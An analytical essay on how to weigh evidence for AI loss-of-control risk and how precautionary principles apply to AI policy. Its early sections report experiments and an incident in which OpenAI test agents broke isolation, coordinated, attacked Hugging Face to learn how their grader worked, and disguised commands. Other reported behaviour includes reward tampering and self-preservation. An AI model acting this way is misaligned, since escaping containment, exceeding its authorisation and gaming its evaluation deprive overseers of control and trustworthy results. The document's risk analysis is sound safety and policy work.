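Uuk and colleagues sum up the case for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The label describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of harm, though it is easy to misread as "unlikely". A danger with a 60% chance of occurring would get the same label if the only experiments on it were artificial.

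Most of these experiments were artificial. Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models for self-preservation in crises where a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep its goal. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at, and some of the models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate this behaviour. These results show that models can misbehave, but not how often they would in ordinary use. The most rigorous assessment of the 25, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed at situational awareness. But the judgement on this property is the most sensitive to scoring, and more generous marking could change it to "weakly plausible".

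The choice of studies probably makes the danger look better supported than it is, because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential work, and experiments that find nothing alarming attract less attention. Ending the search in August 2025 probably has the opposite effect, because the review covers none of the systems that companies built in 2026.

None of the 25 assessments was rated "reasonable" on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. This may never change for the most dangerous properties. To show beyond doubt that a model can spread across the internet and evade capture, for example, researchers would have to let one try. A sceptic who won't believe in the danger without a realistic demonstration is asking for an experiment that no responsible laboratory would run.

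### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 something close to such an experiment happened by accident. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep offline and isolated from one another. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers.

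The agents were trying to pass a test, but many had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake by the people who wrote them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. The scorer did not check their methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

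The incident is good evidence that today's agents can go far beyond what anyone has authorised, in large numbers, and help one another do it. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, although others refused. The networks were real and nobody had staged the attack, so this evidence is much less artificial than that from the earlier experiments. The incident also bears on situational awareness, because the agents reasoned at length about how OpenAI would grade them.

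The agents' behavior in this test is very weak evidence about extinction. Trying to fool a scorer is very different from trying to kill anybody. RAND's team thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction, and the agents showed only some deception. METR found that they had disguised commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI began shutting the test down on 19 July, once its staff noticed the behavior. Agents that threatened humanity would have to keep going after people tried to stop them, and these agents did not demonstrate that.

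The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face one, across all the major AI companies. This count is hard to interpret because it depends on how many agents the companies run and how closely anyone watches them.

### Whether bad engineering explains it

Many commentators think the incident is better evidence about OpenAI than about AI. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company for neglecting very basic engineering. She says talk of autonomous agents is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look unstoppable. Breakthrough Journal points out that training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave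 the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured environment, and switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems eventually produce.

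OpenAI accepts many of these facts. It found that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when its models run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that conclusion by running the system on an incident it already understood.

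The part of this explanation that concerns training is consistent with the fear of losing control. People who fear it have long predicted that developers would reward the wrong behaviour without noticing and that models would repeat it in other settings. Knowing that training caused a model's behaviour doesn't remove the need for caution about that model. Whether to worry about other models depends on how many developers make the same mistake.

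Poor containment is a better reason to discount the incident. If ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents, their escape is weak evidence about whether people can contain more capable ones. But OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI also admits that an internal team saw earlier warning signs in late May (forbidden messages and internet use), and that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A company that misses such signs now may miss them again when its systems are more dangerous, so governments have to count carelessness as part of the risk.

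### How far one incident should move anybody

The two readings differ about a single ratio. Take as the dangerous hypothesis that the usual ways of training AI will produce agents that companies can't keep under control once those agents surpass people. When new evidence comes in, probability theory gives the rule

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

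Suppose somebody has a 5% credence in the hypothesis, which is odds of 1 to 19. She thinks that an incident like July's is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Her odds become 3 to 19, and her credence 3/22, or about 14%. Other ratios would lead her elsewhere:

| How many times likelier the incident is if the hypothesis is true | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
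| 1.2 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 34% |

Someone who thinks a careless company would have had this accident whether or not future AI is controllable should choose a ratio near 1. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which suggests a higher ratio, but neither OpenAI nor its critics give a figure. They could agree on every fact about July and still disagree about the ratio, because it depends on how often such accidents would happen if AI were easy to control, and nobody has a record of that.

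The probability of extinction is lower than the credence in the dangerous hypothesis if extinction might not happen even when the hypothesis is true. If extinction has a one in five chance when the hypothesis is true, and no chance otherwise, then raising the credence from 5% to about 14% raises the probability of extinction from 1% to about 2.7%.

The ratio can be applied separately to each of the dozens of incidents only if they are independent. Three independent incidents, each three times as likely under the dangerous hypothesis, would raise someone's probability for that hypothesis from 5% to 27/46, or 59%. But if all three came from the same flaw in the same training method, the second and third would add little to the first. The inquiries into causes that METR wants would therefore make a large difference to what anyone should believe.

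Another trap is to change one's credence in a way one could have predicted. *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains that nobody can consistently think their own credence is more likely than not to double later. Today's credence should already be the average of the credences one expects to have later. Suppose that before July the woman in the example had thought such an incident 60% likely, and had known that it would raise her credence to 14%. Her average would then have been at least 60% × 14%, or about 8%, so she couldn't consistently have been at 5%. She should have been more worried beforehand or less moved by the incident. By the same rule, an incident can raise her credence only if its absence would have lowered it. If she had thought it 30% likely, a summer without one should have lowered her credence from 5% to about 1.3%.

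### The bomb and the atmosphere

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that one break-in is far too little evidence for such claims. Among other claims, it disputes Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. It presents the physicists who built the atomic bomb as a model of how to treat such warnings.

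In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The explosion would heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, and the energy they released would heat the air around them. The fire could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air radiated it away. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated the chance as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the Los Alamos physicists could not rule out such a fire when they exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

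A year later Teller and two colleagues wrote a report on the problem. They replaced the missing measurements with an estimate based on the size of the nuclei, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and warned that their finding might not hold for far larger bombs. In the early 1950s American scientists built an accelerator to measure the reactions, and learned that fusion was even less likely than the report had assumed.

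Homeland Security Newswire is right that the physicists investigated a frightening idea with discipline. But Teller didn't have to prove that the air would burn before anyone took him seriously. The people who wanted to explode the bomb took on the task of showing that the air wouldn't burn. Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" (Nautilus, *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world*). Yet when the public began to worry, he called the concern "very well taken" and wrote that it needed to be examined in great detail (Bethe, 1946).

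The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is correct as arithmetic, since a low starting credence needs a large likelihood ratio to overcome it. Cheaper measures, however, need a smaller ratio to justify them. The £1 trillion programme of safety tests is worth buying only if catastrophe is more than 5% likely, but at £100 billion the threshold falls to 0.5%. To justify the expensive programme, a sceptic who starts at 0.1% would need evidence about 53 times likelier if the dangerous hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the cheaper programme, the evidence would need to be only about 5 times likelier.

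*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes an AI equivalent of the bomb calculation, which would use realistic tests of how well weaker overseers manage stronger systems to estimate the probability that a powerful system escapes control. It calls this probability the *Compton constant*, after an apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first atomic bomb test because he and his colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. The constant would cover only one attempt at control, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. An independent 1% chance of escape in each of 20 generations of AI would mean about an 18% chance of at least one escape.

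Nitrogen is easier to study than AI because it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The agents in July, by contrast, tried to work out what their scorer would check and practised tampering with the record it would read. AI also has no known equivalent of radiated heat that would let a single comparison settle the matter.

Developers could still leave a wide margin where they lack measurements, as the physicists did. They could assume that a model will try to escape and then show that it would fail. This may be easy for a weak model. Black and colleagues, for example, found that the models they tested lacked abilities that self-replication requires. For a strong model, developers would have to account for every way out, including those nobody has discovered, and OpenAI's validated environment shows how hard that is.

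### Warnings that did not come true

People who warn about AI lose credibility whenever a new model arrives and nothing terrible happens. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander argues that they often lose more than they should. He imagines a doctor warning a patient that 100 mg of a new drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned that one of the doses might kill, not that any particular dose would.

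How much a false alarm should count against the people who raised it depends on how confident they were. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories, one that each step in AI development carries a 2% risk of disaster and the other that it carries none. After three safe steps, her credence in the first theory should fall only from 50% to 48.5%, because three safe steps were probable under that theory too. If the first theory had put the risk at 90% a step, her credence in it should fall to about 0.1%. People who say that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by a given year should therefore lose nearly all their credibility on this point if the year passes without disaster, while those who say that the next model might be dangerous should lose very little.

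Alexander also distinguishes dangers that keep growing from those that don't. Every drug is poisonous at some dose, and an old man is more likely to die each year. But the risk that a political party will abolish democracy doesn't have to keep rising until it happens, so an activist who predicts it before every election adds nothing by repeating the warning. Alexander puts AI in the first group because it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists.

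This is convincing for the dangers he names, and AI agents have since hacked a company without being asked to. It is less convincing for extinction, because there may be no level of ability at which AI kills everyone. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that such a threshold lies within the next ten steps of AI progress, with each step equally likely, and a 10% chance that there is no threshold.

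| Safe steps so far | Credence that there is a threshold | Chance that the next step crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

As someone takes more steps safely, she should increasingly doubt that the danger exists, but for a long time she should also grow more afraid of the next step. A sceptic who points to failed warnings and a worrier who says that this model could be the dangerous one can therefore both be reasoning correctly from the same record. The sceptic is wrong only if he concludes that, because the danger is less likely to exist, he can take the next step without checking for it.

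The table depends on her having committed to ten steps. A forecaster who moves the threshold further away after every safe step will never have to give up her belief, and other people have no reason to keep listening to her.

### Who has to prove what

If the evidence stays incomplete, much depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on whoever wants to restrict others. Homeland Security Newswire puts a similar duty on experts who warn of catastrophe, since most people can't check their claims and have to trust them. It adds that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against human extinction. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so a society that made inventors disprove every one would never permit anything new.

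The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they create the risk and hold most of the evidence about it. METR could study the July incident only because OpenAI invited it in, for a total of six days, and OpenAI kept the right to remove unpublished information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that, while writing, it kept in mind that companies might not invite outsiders again. Critics who must prove the danger therefore need help from the companies they are criticising. They also face the limit that Uuk and colleagues describe, because nobody should run the experiment that would prove their case.

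Nobody can prove that an AI system that hasn't been built yet will be safe, or that it will be catastrophic, so a government that puts the whole burden of proof on either developers or critics has decided the dispute before looking at any evidence. It makes more sense to set the burden claim by claim, and to require more proof when the stakes of being wrong are higher. A company that says its test environment will contain AI agents is making a claim about its own equipment, so it should have to show this before it puts hundreds of capable agents inside. A campaigner who wants every country to stop building advanced AI for decades is asking people to give up a great deal, and should offer them stronger evidence than a series of "weakly plausible" findings.

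## What the precautionary principle asks for

A government that adjusts the standard of proof to the stakes is already applying a version of the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that call for, or permit, protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will come. Most of these rules come from environmental and health policy, where regulators had often waited for proof that came too late. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time researchers had proved it, severe damage was often unavoidable.

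The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and states that governments must not put off cost-effective protective measures just because scientists aren't yet fully certain of the threat.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version of the principle at the Wingspread conference. They said that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established how the activity causes the harm. They put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They also wanted open, democratic decisions that followed a review of every alternative, including not going ahead.

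### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Both versions have three parts. A *harm condition* sets how bad the threatened outcome must be, a *knowledge condition* sets how much evidence of the threat is needed, and a *remedy* is what people must do when a threat meets both. For example, a rule might require a factory's owner to publish what the factory discharges if studies show that its waste is probably killing the fish in a river. The rule becomes stricter if it also covers waste that only makes fish ill, if a single suggestive study is enough, or if the owner has to close the factory.

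In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem quotes a much harsher version that applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to a catastrophe.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Full certainty isn't needed | Don't use doubt as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
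| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Take precautions, and make the activity's supporters prove their case |
| Plausible mechanism | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism exists | Phase out the activity or restrict it significantly |

A version of the principle can be strict in one part and lenient in another, though people often call whole versions weak or strong. The Wingspread version would cover an AI tutor that slightly damaged children's eyesight, which the plausible-mechanism version would ignore. But the plausible-mechanism version can end an activity, while a warning label might satisfy the Wingspread version. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation and concludes that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength.

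Experts can also build caution into the way they use evidence. When toxicologists find a dose that does animals no harm, they usually divide it by 100 to set an acceptable dose for people. They leave this margin because they don't know how sensitive people are, not because they believe people are 100 times as sensitive. An AI developer could leave a similar margin, without believing in any particular catastrophe scenario, by treating a model as dangerous once it completes most of a dangerous task in a test.

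### Three versions applied to AI

A government could require companies to report serious incidents to a public body, require independent auditors to test each powerful model before release, or halt *frontier training*, the training of models more capable than any that exist today. The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle covers only the environment, so we will assume that the government rewrites it to cover harm from AI.

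| Version | Incident reporting | Mandatory audits | Halt to frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Doubt is no reason to delay it if it is cost-effective | The same | The same, but it is much harder to show that a halt is cost-effective |
| Wingspread | Counts as a precaution, though a mild one | Fits well, because developers have to make the case for safety | Allowed, after a comparison with the alternatives |
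| Plausible mechanism | Not enough | Enough only if a failed audit can block a release | Enough |

The Rio version rules out using doubt as a reason to wait. A minister would break the rule by refusing to require incident reports because nobody has proved that AI is dangerous, or by waiting for a demonstration that would be too dangerous to run. But a minister who thinks the reports would cost more than they are worth can reject them without breaking the rule. The rule also allows Cowen's case for going ahead, because his case depends mostly on what America would lose by holding back.

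A government that required only incident reports would have taken a precaution, but it would find it hard to defend a claim to have met the Wingspread version if developers never had to show that their models were safe.

Under the plausible-mechanism version, incident reports are not enough, because companies could still train whatever they liked. Whether this version applies depends on what counts as a plausible mechanism. RAND's researchers found that powerful greenhouse gases could physically cause extinction, but they found no clear role for AI in releasing them. Even a government that adopted this harsh rule would still have to argue about specific routes to catastrophe.

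### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the principle is either trivial or self-defeating. In "The Paralyzing Principle" (*Regulation*, 2002), he writes that "no reasonable person could object" to weak versions. His main target is a strong version that requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

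Regulation also brings possible risks. If a government halts frontier training, the next pandemic might kill people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved, or a less careful country might take the lead. If it requires audits, somebody might steal a powerful model from an auditor. If it publishes incident reports, criminals might learn from them. If it does nothing, people might lose control of AI. The strong version forbids all four choices, even though the government has to make one of them.

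The charge that weak versions are trivial is easier to answer, because people do use lack of proof as a reason to do nothing, as they did with asbestos. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle against both charges. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also reviewed cases that critics had called excessive precaution, and found that the government had often not regulated at all or had taken only a mild step, such as requiring a warning label on American products that contained saccharin. He concludes that harmful delay is the more systematic mistake. His review is useful evidence, but it probably misses some of the harm that precaution causes, because a historian can't count the people who died because nobody developed a drug that would have saved them.

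The charge of self-defeat is harder to answer, and Steel finds several common replies inadequate. One is to consider only the danger people have in mind, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics, and ignore the resistant bacteria that the drugs may breed. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and serious side effect. Another reply is that governments have a stronger duty not to do harm than to do good. But regulating is itself a government action, so this duty would count against harmful regulations instead of supporting them.

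A third answer is to ignore any danger below a fixed minimum of evidence, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose frontier training without limits has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a halt by one country has a 1.5% chance because a less careful rival would take the lead. Both exceed the minimum, so the principle still forbids both options.

Sunstein has proposed a narrower principle, which applies only to catastrophic harm and calls for precautions even when nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is. He has also argued that officials underestimate catastrophes when they leave out the social and psychological damage that follows the direct harm. This principle avoids paralysis over small risks, such as criminals learning something from an incident report. But it doesn't help when both the activity and the precaution might lead to catastrophe. Cowen and others fear that a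 halt to AI development might do so if China ignored it.

### Steel's two requirements

Steel's own solution is to make the parts of the principle fit one another, which he calls *proportionality*. It consists of two requirements:

- *Consistency*: a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that the same version also recommends against.
- *Efficiency*: among the precautions that a version can consistently recommend, people should choose the cheapest.

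To apply them, a government first picks a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the harm. It then looks for the least demanding knowledge condition that lets the principle recommend something consistently. With the figures above, and only those two options, a minimum of 1% fails because it rules out both the training and the halt, while a minimum of 1.6% rules out only the training. Unlike a fixed minimum, Steel's standard of evidence can rise until it no longer rules out the remedy. It can't rise without limit, because Steel also holds that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction on a serious threat. A standard that nobody could meet until the catastrophe had happened would break that rule.

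However, nobody has figures as exact as 2% and 1.5% for AI. If a government can say only that training could plausibly lead to catastrophe and that a halt by one country could too, it has no standard for choosing between them. It can still look for a precaution that doesn't itself risk catastrophe. Audits probably qualify, if the auditors keep the models secure. Incident reporting also qualifies and is cheaper, but it mostly works after something has gone wrong, so it is the more efficient choice only if it would meet the safety target as well as audits would.

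Steel's requirements therefore favour measures with mild side effects, but they don't guarantee that such measures will be enough. If audits would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 2% to 1.9%, a government that chose them would be consistent but nearly as exposed as before. People who want a halt could correctly reply that an enforced worldwide halt would leave no rival to take the lead, but they would have to show that governments could enforce it.

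### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner takes a different approach, which is to use *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only in a narrow set of cases. He adapts his conditions from John Rawls:

- People cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or their estimates are extremely insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure.
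- The options that maximin rejects could turn out unacceptably badly.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

His everyday example is insurance. A family that insures its house gives up a little money, which it won't miss much, to avoid ruin.

*Insecure estimates.* Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI meet this condition fairly well. Forecasters' estimates differ enormously, and the public's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. The condition is less clearly met for much smaller disasters, such as one that kills 50 people, because forecasters' estimates are close together. A government planning for such disasters has less reason to set probabilities aside.

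*Little interest in further gains.* Whether this condition holds depends on what the government gives up. Few people would mind much if audits delayed each new model by two months, but a halt of several decades might deprive some of them of a cure for their cancer. A healthy person in a rich country may be content without better AI, but a patient with a fatal disease has no acceptable outcome to settle for. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Many people would say this of human extinction, though they accept small risks to their own lives whenever they drive to a restaurant.

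*Unacceptable alternatives.* No outcome is more unacceptable than extinction. But the precaution must also guarantee an acceptable worst case, and most AI policies can't. A model may pass its audit and still escape control, so the worst outcome is the same with or without audits. Maximin then gives no reason to choose audits, even if they would halve the risk. A halt by one country also leaves extinction possible if another country carries on. Of these measures, only a lasting halt that every country obeys might rule out extinction through advanced AI, but it also requires people to give up the most.

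So the conditions about gains and a secure minimum are hard to satisfy together. Cheap safeguards meet only the first, while a worldwide halt might meet only the second. Steel makes the related complaint that the decision is easy when all the conditions hold. Many other rules would give the same advice, so Gardiner's rule is little help with the hard trade-offs that governments face.

People could also favour worst-case reasoning without Gardiner's first condition. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for it. One is that people who can't settle on precise probabilities should decide as if the odds were bad, and the other is that people may give bad outcomes extra weight. Someone who accepts the second could remain cautious about AI even if forecasters agreed on the odds.

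### What makes an outcome realistic

Doubts about specific scenarios matter most when applying Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic. A rule based only on worst outcomes needs some such requirement, because anyone can invent a terrible outcome. If the requirement were a minimum probability, people who distrust the probabilities could never apply it.

The philosopher David Resnik's version of the principle calls for reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He suggests ways to judge plausibility without assigning a probability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his criteria include coherence, precision, precedent, analogy, simplicity and explanatory power. The claim that phone masts spread a virus fails the coherence test, since radio waves can't carry one. Teller's fear in 1942 that an atomic bomb would set fire to the air passed that test,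 because nuclei do fuse at high temperatures. The danger seemed far less realistic once he and his colleagues had compared the energy gained with the energy lost, which they could do without first agreeing on the odds of disaster.

Loss of control over AI does reasonably well on several of these signs. Researchers have described it precisely enough to list properties an AI system would need for it to happen, and to test for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face against their instructions are a partial precedent. No known law of nature rules out a machine that can outwit people. Extinction does worse because it requires further steps that have no precedent, such as an AI system finding the last isolated communities or keeping its own machines running without people.

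The fact that one scenario is improbable weakens the case for precaution less than sceptics often suppose. A sceptic who refutes a scenario in which AI causes human extinction through greenhouse gases hasn't shown that extinction is unrealistic, because other routes remain. Showing that AI could never escape human control would rule out many of those routes at once. Even an improbable scenario can be useful to people who fear AI, because it may show that at least one route is consistent with known science.

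Calling an outcome realistic is in some tension with saying that nobody knows how likely it is, because any evidence that makes it realistic is also evidence about its probability. An outcome can meet both conditions only if its probability is vague rather than wholly unknown. Someone who is confident that the chance of an AI catastrophe lies between 0.5% and 20% can call it realistic and still be unable to say whether an expensive precaution is worth the money. But a superforecaster who put the risk close to zero would probably deny that it is realistic, and listing signs of plausibility might not change his mind. The same signs would also count some dangers of precaution as realistic, such as a hostile government gaining permanent power because its rivals held back.

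### Stefánsson's proofs

Most defenders of precaution accept that a large enough benefit can justify a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) gives AI research as an example. Stefánsson says most people support it because they want fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses, even though it plausibly raises the risk of catastrophe. He shows that such trade-offs are surprisingly hard to combine with a precautionary rule.

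A rule that allows trade-offs has to ignore some risk, or else the slightest increase would outweigh any benefit. It could ignore small *differences* in risk. The rule would then be to prefer the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad, the chances aren't negligible, and one is sufficiently higher than the other. Stefánsson proves that this rule conflicts with two plausible assumptions, as long as the risk of catastrophe can rise far enough to count as sufficiently higher. The first is that a better chance of ordinary benefits can at least balance some increase in the risk of catastrophe. The second is *transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

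His proof requires only that people can compare likelihoods, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose that a difference in risk of one percentage point is enough for the precautionary rule to apply. Plan 0 for AI development carries a 2% risk of catastrophe. Plan 1 carries 2.1% and brings enough extra benefit to be at least as good as Plan 0. Plan 2 carries 2.2% and is at least as good as Plan 1, and so on up to Plan 10, which carries 3%. By transitivity, Plan 10 is at least as good as Plan 0. But its risk is one percentage point higher, so Plan 0 is better under the precautionary rule.

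The rule could instead overlook a small *total*, and ignore any catastrophic risk below a certain threshold. That avoids the conflict with transitivity, but it leads to another. Suppose that the threshold is 1%, and two companies each want to release a useful model with an independent 0.6% risk of catastrophe. Considered separately, each release is below the threshold and better than no release. Together they carry a risk of

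1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%,

so the rule says that releasing neither is better than releasing both. The planner's judgement of the parts contradicts her judgement of the whole. To avoid this, Stefánsson argues, she would have to assess all the policies and products that she will ever consider at the same time, which is obviously impossible.

Defenders can deny that any ordinary benefit makes up for a higher risk of catastrophe, but then they would have to oppose even a tiny increase in risk that came with a cure for every disease. Boyer-Kassem argues that catastrophes and ordinary goods may have no common measure of value. Stefánsson answers that people can sometimes rank two things without a common measure. Someone who can't rank a life with more pleasure against a life with more freedom can still be sure that a life with great pleasure and little freedom is at least as good as one with little of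 either. Steel had objected to an earlier proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson because it assumed that benefits could balance a risk exactly, which makes little sense when people have only rough rankings. Stefánsson's proof avoids this problem by assuming only that the benefits can be at least enough to make up for the risk.

Peterson's results don't apply where people can't compare likelihoods at all, though *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* claims to extend them to deep uncertainty and to values without a common measure. They also don't affect the Rio version when people read it as a limit on acceptable excuses, because it then doesn't rank policies. But they make it less likely that a precise rule can determine which AI policy a government should choose, allow sensible trade-offs, and apply to one model at a time.

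### The problem of scope

Whether a government takes precautions can depend on whether it judges models one at a time or together. Suppose each release of a new frontier model carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the government takes precautions whenever the risk of what it is judging exceeds 1%. No single release would lead it to take precautions, but eleven releases judged together would, because their combined risk is about 1.1%.

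| Releases judged together | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

If the government judges each release separately, it will never take precautions, and by the hundredth release it will have accepted a total risk of 9.5%. If it judges all 100 together, it should take precautions before the first.

The risks need not be independent for this to happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual training method is dangerous, in which case every release has a 1% risk, and otherwise there is no risk. A single release still has a 0.1% risk at the outset, but 100 releases have a risk of

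10% × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 6.3%.

Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that serious risks typically build up in this way, so a precautionary principle can prevent much only if it governs a series of choices over time. But such a principle can also encourage procrastination. Its threshold is usually vague, so one more step never seems to cross it. People also tend to disregard risks they have already survived. After ten safe releases, the eleventh adds the same 0.1% risk as the first, so a government that considers only future risks will find it just as acceptable.

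Vredenburgh applies this to AI. She argues that if a government judges a single system on its own, the precautionary principle will probably favour using it, because it adds very little risk and may improve medical care or public services. If the government judges all such systems together, the principle will probably favour caution. She finds the problem clearest for harm that accumulates as hospitals, banks and armies all come to depend on AI, but it also arises for sudden catastrophes if each slightly more advanced model adds a little to the total risk. Because the two ways of judging lead to opposite conclusions, a government can't avoid the problem by choosing a policy that both support.

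Vredenburgh expects politics and culture to decide the scope, and slow action on climate change makes her pessimistic about what politicians will choose. The remaining hope would be that an accident frightens people into a ban. She points out that a regulator who kept the rules lax hoping for such an accident would be using the victims as a mere means, and that the accident would have to be bad enough to change policy without destroying humanity. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade company leaders to endorse a slower pace, but it didn't lead to a ban.

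A rule that compared expected costs and benefits would be much less sensitive to scope. If a catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, a 0.1% risk has an expected cost of £100 billion. A release that brings benefits of £150 billion is worth it, and so is a series of 100 such releases, with expected benefits of about £14 trillion against an expected cost of £9.5 trillion. If each release brought benefits of £50 billion, neither the single release nor the series would be worth it. Precautionary rules give answers that change with scope mainly because they have thresholds. However, people who adopted such a rule because they had no reliable probabilities can't calculate expected value instead, and expected value gives the same answer at every scope only if costs and benefits simply add up.

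Some choices of scope are still better than others. Judging each release separately is a poor choice because a company could evade the rule by splitting one upgrade with a 2% risk into ten with a 0.2% risk each. The world would be no safer, so the rule should treat the ten upgrades like the single one. Judging everything a government will ever permit as a whole is also a poor choice, because the combined risk of roads, vaccines, dams and power stations would exceed almost any threshold, and the rule would then block whatever came next.

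A more defensible choice is to group activities that share a source of danger and that the same body can control. Models trained by similar methods belong together, because a flaw in the method may affect them all. The body that judges them should oversee enough of them to assess their combined risk. If five companies each made 20 of the 100 releases, each would see a risk of only about 2% from its own models, while a government that supervised all five would see 9.5%. The boundary is still inexact, since training methods change gradually and some developers work in other countries, but this approach gives a reason to judge the course of AI development as a whole that doesn't depend on wanting a cautious answer.

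A government that took this course would have to decide in advance how much total risk the whole series of releases may carry, and track how much of it companies had used. If it allowed 1%, and companies used all of that on ten safe releases, it would have to refuse an eleventh model even if that model was no more dangerous than the first and might be more useful. It would also need at least a rough estimate of the risk from each release, which many people hoped the precautionary principle would make unnecessary.

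## Rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who have only a rough estimate of a risk, or none at all. In an invented example for comparing these rules, a government can let companies proceed with advanced AI, let them proceed with safeguards such as mandatory audits, or pause development. It doesn't know whether AI is benign, dangerous in a way that safeguards would control, or dangerous in a way that only a pause would prevent. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, and −1,000 stands for a catastrophe.

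| | AI is benign | Dangerous, but safeguards suffice | Dangerous, and only a pause helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 90 | 80 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 40 | 40 | 40 |

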